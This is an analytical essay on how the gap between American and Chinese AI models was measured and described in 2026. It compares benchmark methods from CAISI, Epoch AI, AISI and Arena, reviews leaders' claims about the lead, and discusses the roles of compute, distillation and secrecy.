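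A fair count would compare every estimate a government made over some period, right or wrong, with its outcome. Wohlstetter did this for one kind of forecast over one decade, and Miller did it for another kind, using 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation. Neither found that a government always errs in the same direction. The histories are more useful for learning how an estimate can go wrong than for judging how likely that is.

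## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Published figures for the American lead in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to eight months. The analysts had chosen different tasks, converted scores into dates differently, and measured on different days. Nobody can count AI capability the way American analysts could eventually count Soviet missile launchers, but outsiders can test any released model. They can therefore check estimates of the lead much sooner than analysts could check the missile estimates of the 1950s.

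### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. When it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it published the model's scores on each test but did not estimate the gap in months. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

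To combine the results of many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from psychology for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each AI model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results at once, which lets it compare models that took different tests. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those 460 points multiply the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

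CAISI then plots the scores against release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. SPAR (2026), a research program, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that labs' own figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs.

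The table shows how V4 Pro did on each of CAISI's nine tests, next to GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | – | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 73% | 81% |
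| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 99% |

### The dispute over CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the first three tests in the table explain most of the gap. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on those three and by four points on the other six. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench because it is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These three tests make up half of V4 Pro's result, because CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight and ran V4 Pro on only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning.

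CAISI's report contains a partial answer. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick them because V4 Pro did badly. The other six tests also leave less room for a gap between the models, especially in mathematics, where both score at least 96%. Private tests also have an advantage, since a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. If PortBench, CAISI's private test, were unfair to Chinese models in particular, V4 Pro should do worse on it than an American model with similar scores on public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini scores within a point of V4 Pro on the public SWE-Bench Verified and slightly below it on PortBench.

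Brand and Lambert's other objection is harder to answer. CAISI gives every model the same simple software for working on a task and a fixed limit on how much text it can use, whereas programmers use tools such as Claude Code that developers train their models to work with. Equal conditions make the comparison fair but may not show what each model can do at its best. Brand and Lambert disagree about what better testing would find, because Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

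Test conditions affect the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from Z.ai, the Chinese developer, on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a gap of six months. V4 Pro's gap in April was eight months, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests.

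### A gap for every day

Epoch AI also uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each test a difficulty and a slope, which reflects how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. To measure the gap, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and counts how long ago the best American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

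That series runs only to December 2025. Epoch AI later compared open and closed models instead of countries, which is a fair substitute because most leading Chinese models have been open. It found that open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or eight points on the index.

Those eight points convert to different amounts of time depending on the method. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points should take about seven months. It also compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier advances in jumps, so a follower can be many points behind even if the leader passed the follower's current score only recently. Using the same scores, an analyst who divides points by the average pace can get nearly twice the lead of one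 who counts the months since the leader passed that score.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's April 2026 model, an estimated score of 152, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. At the frontier's average pace, that range covers about nine months of progress, so a reported gap of "four months" can be far less exact than it sounds.

### The gap between releases

A backward-looking gap also grows between the follower's releases. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model in June that matches the American level of January. The gap that day is five months. If no Chinese lab releases anything better, the gap grows to eight months by September, even if Chinese researchers have worked as fast as ever. If a new model in October matches the American level of May, the gap falls from nine months back to five.

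An analyst who measures only on release days would report a gap of five months both times. An analyst who measures every day, as Epoch AI does, would report an average of seven months. Both figures would be correct, but a newspaper that compared them might wrongly conclude that China had gained two months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap by comparing release dates, and only for hacking skills. It gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI put the overall gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. This figure is sometimes quoted as if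 it covered AI in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the gap in general ability at four to eight months in December 2025, using other organizations' data.

The two governments' institutes, CAISI and AISI, used different tests and both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. This makes the four-month gap one of the better-supported estimates in this field, though it covers only one model and one subject. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how later open models will compare.

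### What a 2.7% gap means

The most widely reported figure of 2026 came from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used these ratings to compare the two countries. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, the American model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

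Stanford expressed the difference as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win as often as before, but the percentage would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

The figure was still widely repeated. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the 39 points and the 2.7% together, and readers could easily have taken the percentage to mean that the Chinese model was 97.3% as good. The lead did shrink a great deal over three years, from 278 points to 29 in May 2026 (Arena, 2026), which lowered the American model's expected share of the votes from 83% to 54%. But it didn't shrink steadily. By Stanford's measure, DeepSeek R1 had come within 0.4% in February 2025, and the American lead was wider a year later.

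Arena measures which answer people prefer. When two models both handle an everyday question well, a vote between them may come down to tone or layout. So a near-even split is weak evidence that the models are equally good at tasks most voters never ask for and couldn't judge, such as research mathematics or breaking into a network.

Other percentages have the same problem to a lesser degree. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Test scores do have a zero, but the percentage still depends on the questions. Adding a hundred questions that every model can answer would shrink the gap even if the models stayed the same.

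### Kimi K3 on different tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave it 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests. The two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60 and 59. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to rank first on Arena for building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking.

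A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and scored how far they got toward a working attack. In another, models tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

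| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, building web pages (rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 |
| FrontierMath, hardest problems | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network, average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

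UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to access it. Their overall cyber score for it comes from ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wide margin of error. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, and ordinary users don't get those versions. Even so, the difference is too large and too consistent across the two tests to be chance.

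The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which could explain why it is weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples to learn from. This is plausible for hacking but doesn't explain the poor mathematics result, since no developer blocks difficult mathematics. A simpler explanation for both is that Moonshot concentrated on other skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that 24 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's own announcement covered vision or agent tasks, none covered hacking, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

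The lead in months also depends on the choice of index. The same article puts Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Kimi K3 is strong at agentic tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The article's author prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for how difficult each test is, and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. If past trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but will never do so on Epoch AI's.

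Both figures are open to doubt. 4o4-ai's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarizes Nathan Lambert's criticism that a high place on the Artificial Analysis index may not reflect a model's performance in real use, and that developers adjust their training to raise their scores. Kimi K3's score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index was the article's own calculation, based partly on Moonshot's self-reported results, with an error range of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's dated scores for American models, that range is consistent with a gap of about three to seven months.

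A single score also leaves out cost and speed. On a test of office work, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second, behind Fable 5, but Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. For a company with a million such tasks, the American lead may be larger than the ranking suggests.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Extending that line in June would have predicted a model about this good, although the headlines implied a bigger departure.

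### The figures at the end of 2026

Reports since the summer have differed on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Mozilla's September report put China's open models four months behind. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave the gap as around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

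These reports don't necessarily conflict. A percentage can't be compared with a number of months, and Ahmed's nine-month figure describes where Chinese models may end up. The time between releases could also explain much of such an increase. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 roughly matched an American model from early February 2026. If no Chinese lab had released a better model by early December, the gap would have grown from five months to ten without any change in the pace of Chinese research. July's five-month figure may therefore be out of date by December, depending on what has been released since.

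In March 2026, SPAR compared several ways of measuring the gap and found that the largest result was nearly five times the smallest. A government would find it more useful to ask about a particular capability than to average such figures. For example, cyber tests are relevant to a ministry worried about cyberattacks but mostly irrelevant to a company choosing a coding assistant.

### Models that outsiders can't test

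All these measurements depend on the models that labs allow others to test. Leaving out a powerful secret American model makes the forward-looking gap look too short, because the follower has further to go than the measurement shows. It makes the backward-looking gap look too short only if the secret model passed the follower's level before any released model did, however strong the secret model is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that including Mythos Preview doesn't change Kimi K3's backward-looking gap. Other American models had passed Kimi K3's level before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

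Delays before release affect the backward-looking gap too. If American labs finish their models three months before releasing them, and Chinese labs one month before, a five-month gap between release dates means a seven-month gap between completion dates. According to the article, release dates probably do understate the gap, because American labs do more safety testing, which could add about a month. If Chinese labs began to hold back their best models for longer than American labs do, release dates would overstate the gap.

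Governments have slightly more information than the public. CAISI tested the restricted Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench in the July assessment of GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in that comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Officials who saw only the public models' scores would have put the American lead on this benchmark at 20 points instead of 36. CAISI doesn't have access to Chinese labs' unreleased models, so it can correct for secrecy only on the American side.

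### How fast research is moving

A lab's research speed matters at least as much as its current model and is even harder for outsiders to see. Suppose two countries each gain 14 points a year on a capability index and the follower is six points behind. Both the backward-looking and the forward-looking gap are about five months. Now suppose AI systems begin to speed up research in the leading country, doubling its pace to 28 points a year, while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year the follower is 20 points behind. The backward-looking gap has grown to just under nine months, but the forward-looking gap has grown to 17 months. If the leader doesn't release its new models, public tests won't detect any of this.

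The best outside evidence that such a speed-up may have begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

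Readers can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is real, and it also makes advanced labs in Ding's model publish fewer warnings. But rivals see METR's conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it, so a Chinese lab could take the estimate as a reason to hurry or dismiss it as advertising. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, and no outside evaluator has published anything similar about a Chinese lab. Without such an estimate, nobody can say whether the American lead is growing at the rate in the example or whether Chinese research has sped up as well.

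Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026, the company said it had seen no significant acceleration, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had kept rising at the same rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later named recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29.

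Both statements could be true if AI is doing much of the work but each improvement is getting harder to find, which would keep progress steady. Alternatively, something may have changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than the October statement would allow. A rival that read only the interview would plan for DeepMind's progress to be speeding up, rather than holding steady as the October statement described. If METR's estimate and DeepMind's October statement are both right, Anthropic was also pulling away from DeepMind, which a single figure for the American lead would not show.

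## What leaders say about the lead, and which assumptions go untested

Since 2024, prominent people have put China anywhere from "nanoseconds" to three years behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI's measurements over a longer period range only from four to 14 months. The table lists some of these people's claims and any basis they gave. A dash means the account of the remark gives no basis.

| Date | Speaker | Claim about China's position | Basis |
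|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former Google chief executive | Two or three years behind | China's shortage of chips |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI | Six to nine months behind | Comparison of language models |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | Level or very close | New Chinese models |
| March 2025 | Lee | Three months behind in some areas, ahead in others | DeepSeek's efficient use of chips |
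| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Three to six months behind | – |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive | "Nanoseconds" behind | – |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models | Under 20% chance of overtaking in three to five years | Limited compute |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive | Six months behind | Recent Chinese models |
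| January 2026 | President Trump | Behind "by a lot" | – |
| July 2026 | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy | Six to nine months behind | Average across models |
| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | About six months behind | Access to chips |
| November 2026 | Lee | Six to 12 months behind | – |

### What they actually said

American officials set a goal for the lead before they put a number on it. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where Washington had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He didn't say how far ahead American AI models were or should be. The first controls on AI chips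 followed a month later.

At a Harvard forum in October 2026, Jake Sullivan said the US lead in models "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so" and called it material, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed at the same event that the United States was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck". They may have agreed on the size of the gap and differed only on whether six months is a lot.

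Schmidt's estimate moved furthest. According to the transcript site CEOInterviews, he told Bloomberg in about May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, which he called "an eternity" in his world. Epoch AI's measured gap peaked that month, at 14 months. Unless he meant the time China would need to catch up, his estimate was at least ten months too high. By November he had seen new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him admitting that he had been wrong. He thought China had caught up or was "very close behind".

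That same month The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported Schmidt as saying that the United States was falling behind, and wrote of China's "newfound lead". In the remarks it quotes, he never says that China was ahead, and the closest he comes is saying that Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". He may have said more than the newspaper quoted, but anyone who repeats its paraphrase attributes a stronger view to him than the quotes support.

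Lee's estimate of China's lag has fallen and then risen again. In September 2024 he said the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months, NBC DFW reported. After DeepSeek released R1, he told Reuters that the gap was probably three months in some areas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). In November 2026 he said six to 12 months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, presents this as a sign that Chinese models are "quickly catching up", but by Lee's estimates China is no closer than it was two years earlier.

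Hassabis told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind", according to Gülen (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) presented this as a suggestion that the gap would close within months. That turns an estimate of the current gap into a forecast that China will draw level, which Hassabis doesn't appear to have made. He doubted that Chinese labs could produce scientific breakthroughs, and blamed their "mindset" more than their talent or hardware. He has since become chair of the company, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

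Chinese company leaders have been more modest about China's position than many Americans have. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin gave his estimate of less than 20%, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives there thought American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Officials tend to speak of goals and dangers instead. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make software flaws easier to find and exploit. His remarks show that he takes American models seriously, but not where he thinks China ranks.

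### Where the figures come from

Hassabis, Chhabra and Sullivan all gave figures of six months or slightly more in 2026, but they may have been repeating the same average, in which case their agreement is not further evidence for it. Epoch AI had published its seven-month average at the start of January, and *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) cited it before the end of the month. Chhabra called his own figure "kind of an average if you look at models".

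Sullivan credited the lead largely to chips. He said China makes about 4% as many as Nvidia, though smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers bring its effective share closer to 40%. Anthropic's May 2026 essay had given a similar figure for Huawei alone, projecting that it would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Sullivan's 4% has the same origin, it describes one company's computing power rather than a whole country's chip count. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026) reports that Huawei accounted for only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025. There is also no accepted way to convert a share of chips into months of lead.

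Intelligence agencies make their own estimates, which outsiders can't check. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in the summer of 2026 that China and Japan had come closer to the American frontier faster than these agencies had anticipated. The article doesn't say what they had anticipated, or when. It also quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that "The timeline is not years, it is months". The warning is about how soon AI will be able to cripple governments and businesses, but a hurried reader could easily think it's about how far China is behind the frontier.

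Some figures come from private conversations. Schmidt said that a meeting had convinced him China was two to two and a half years behind, and he apparently believed this until Chinese companies released models that contradicted it. Other figures have no stated source. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says that China has gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind in what "seems like the blink of an eye", but it cites nobody for the five years. That figure is more than four times the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so it makes the catch-up look faster than it was.

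### What the speakers stand to gain

A small gap can be used to support opposite policies. Sacks argued in June 2025 that overly strict export controls might backfire because Chinese models were only months behind. Chhabra also cited a gap of only months in July 2026, but argued that the United States should tighten controls and stop distillation. The policy a speaker favors depends less on the size of the gap than on whether they think China got close despite the controls or because the controls leaked.

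As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang had a direct interest in saying that China is nanoseconds behind. If it is, the export controls have failed, and selling it chips does America little harm. In January 2026, four months after his remark, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful AI chip, the H200. It imposed a 25% tariff and capped the quantity at half of what Nvidia sells to American customers. The timing doesn't show that his remark influenced the decision, but no one could test "nanoseconds" as an estimate of the gap.

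Opponents of regulation have cited both a large lead and a threatened one as reasons against it. In April 2023 Schmidt rejected a proposed six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China", though he wanted urgent talks on guardrails, Fortune (2023) reported. A year later, when he thought the United States was two or three years ahead, he warned that premature regulation could squander that lead, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. By that estimate, a six-month pause would have used up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead. He might still have thought that too much to lose, but he doesn't seem to have made the calculation in public. Schmidt invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, and has chaired two US government advisory bodies on defense innovation and AI, according to this.kiji.is.

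Sullivan's reputation is at stake because he served in the administration that introduced the chip controls, and an explanation of the lead that starts with chips also defends his policy. Trump's claim to lead "by a lot" reflects well on him. Lee has a Chinese AI company and a venture capital firm that benefit if people think Chinese models are close.

In its essay, Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, limit Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, tighten controls on chip-making tools and act against distillation. Each of these would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Chhabra repeated the call at the Aspen Security Forum on July 15, 2026, where he said that Anthropic had "a pretty good handle on the lead" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had described such estimates in the essay as "necessarily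 uncertain". Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day after Chhabra spoke.

However, the company's interests are mixed. A narrow lead makes the case for controls more urgent, while a wide one would please investors. That July, DW reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sullivan, who has no model to sell, also makes Anthropic's safety argument that a close race tempts companies to skip precautions. He told the Harvard audience that the most important race might be avoiding "a race to the bottom".

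Anthropic considers motive when judging Chinese statements about chip controls, but does so unevenly. It takes executives who say the controls hurt them as confirming that the controls work, and suspects officials and state media who call the controls futile of trying to influence American policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but an executive who says that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect also has something to gain. His company wants the chips, and he may hope that Washington will relax the controls or that Beijing will pay for an alternative. His statement is still better evidence than a newspaper's, since he knows what his engineers lack.

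### Compute as the deciding factor

Anthropic holds that talent, data and algorithms are all irrelevant if a lab has too little compute. It argues that even finding better algorithms requires compute, because labs need it to run experiments. If AI models do more of the research, a lab with more chips can also run more AI researchers. American companies seem to agree, judging by their spending. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

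Chinese models are close to American ones, which is awkward for this view. In a September interview, 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), Lee says DeepSeek gets nearly comparable results with perhaps only 1–3% as many AI chips as its American competitors. According to Chan, many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and many store numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing time. American labs use these techniques too, but Chinese labs depend on them more.

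Lee's percentage is a guess, though, and companies also use chips they don't own. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance train theirs in Southeast Asian data centers. If those reports are right, Chinese labs have been using far more compute to keep up than China's own factories can supply. Their progress would then be consistent with the idea that compute matters, but Anthropic would have less reason for optimism, because the American advantage in compute would be smaller than the 4% figure suggests.

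Chan and Anthropic also disagree about what the controls do to China's chip industry. Anthropic sees little evidence that they have sped it up, and points out Beijing's big investment programs began before the controls. Chan accepts that the programs are older but thinks American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. That could simply be because Nvidia was no longer allowed to sell its best products there. Output is the better test, and Chinese manufacturers aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. They still lack the best machines, so many of the chips on those wafers may not work.

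The evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. Compute limits Chinese labs, as the labs themselves keep saying, but a follower can apparently get within months of the frontier with much less compute. Schmidt described the disappointment in 2024, saying that he and other experts had expected to hold China back by restricting hardware, "and it worked for a while".

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

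Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services. He said their goal is not to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though much American talk assumes it is. In his account, they care more about races in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Robotics is a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a main target of a $138 billion national investment fund. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

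Lee says something similar about companies. He told Fortune that they are "born to make money" and publish their models because of market competition, not a government plan. Fortune also reports that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, so state and market are less separate than he suggests, but taking government money doesn't commit a company to building AGI.

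The view that China isn't racing for AGI has two weaknesses. First, some Chinese companies say they are pursuing it, and Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba. A lab that wants AGI can reach the frontier even if its government doesn't share that ambition, and the government could then take over the result. Second, China's present goals may partly reflect its shortages. Chan lists limited compute and capital among the reasons for China's approach. A larger supply of chips might therefore change Beijing's mind, unless it would prefer factories and robots to a race for AGI anyway.

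Lee takes the second side. He calls it a myth that export controls are the main reason for Chinese frugality, though he also says that the controls have shaped Chinese strategy. Public documents can't settle this, because they are good evidence of what officials tell ministries and provinces to do, which is where most of the money goes, but poor evidence of whether a secret project exists. Some Americans made the mistake Chan warns against when they assumed that Moscow shared their theory of deterrence. It would be a different mistake to assume that a government will carry out a plan because it has published it.

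### Turning a few months into something lasting

Schmidt told a Harvard audience in 2024 that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified". He imagined AI scientists that make discoveries far faster than people, which would give the first country to have them a profound advantage. Anthropic expects the same feedback loop to turn an advantage in compute into "a durable lead in AI itself".

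AI speeding up AI research doesn't by itself lengthen the leader's head start in time. Suppose a lab's pace depends only on how good its models already are, and both countries follow the same path. A follower that is six months behind then stays six months behind, because it always does what the leader did six months earlier. The difference in capability grows, because AI improves more in six months as progress speeds up, but the follower gets its own AI researchers six months after the leader does.

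For the lead to last, something must therefore hold the follower back. The follower might run out of chips, or the leader might use its temporary superiority to win customers and allies, block supplies or sabotage the rival's program. Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028 relies on tighter controls to keep China short of compute, and on American AI attracting partners who widen the market for it. The scenario is coherent, but it depends mostly on policy and markets, and the months of lead only give these time to take effect.

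The best evidence that a short lead can be useful comes from Mythos Preview. With access to the model, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Those flaws stay fixed after rivals catch up, so in this case a lead of a few months produced a lasting defensive benefit. That benefit depended on Anthropic sharing the model with people who had software to fix. The American lead as a whole has not yet produced anything comparable. American models have been ahead since 2023, once by more than a year, but Chinese labs are still within months of them.

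### Keeping secrets

A lead also depends on how quickly others learn what the leader knows. Schmidt has long thought that they learn fast. In 2024 he said that software "is almost impossible to bottle — it leaks". *Eric Schmidt Statement*, his testimony to the US Senate, says that one company's hottest discovery becomes broadly available around the world within a few years. The present gap is shorter than that, which suggests either that discoveries now leak faster or that Chinese labs make many of their own.

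Chhabra blames distillation for narrowing the lead. Without it, he said at Aspen, the United States might have been "a year to 18 months ahead", about twice his estimate of the current lead. He added that nearly all of China's leading labs distill American models and that Anthropic was closing accounts involved in it "on the order of millions of accounts per week". But Anthropic can't observe what Chinese labs would have built without those accounts. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. Chan also doubts that distillation explains most of the Chinese labs' progress. If Neaher and Chan are right, stopping distillation would extend the American lead by less than Chhabra's figures suggest.

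Distillation is hard to stop because even a lab that keeps its model's weights secret earns money by selling the model's answers, which are what a distiller needs. Axios describes another way around a lab's protections. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built a system that switches between other companies' publicly available models, and says the system performs at the level of Mythos. When the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, Anthropic cut off access for everyone. Cutting off access protects a secret, but it can also lose the customers and partners that the lead was supposed to win.

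Chinese labs can keep secrets too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models that it hasn't shown anyone, and that Americans were "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence for this. But an American official who believes that American labs' secrets leak should still have a reason for believing that Chinese labs have none, as well as a reason for the first belief.

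### The argument over the word "race"

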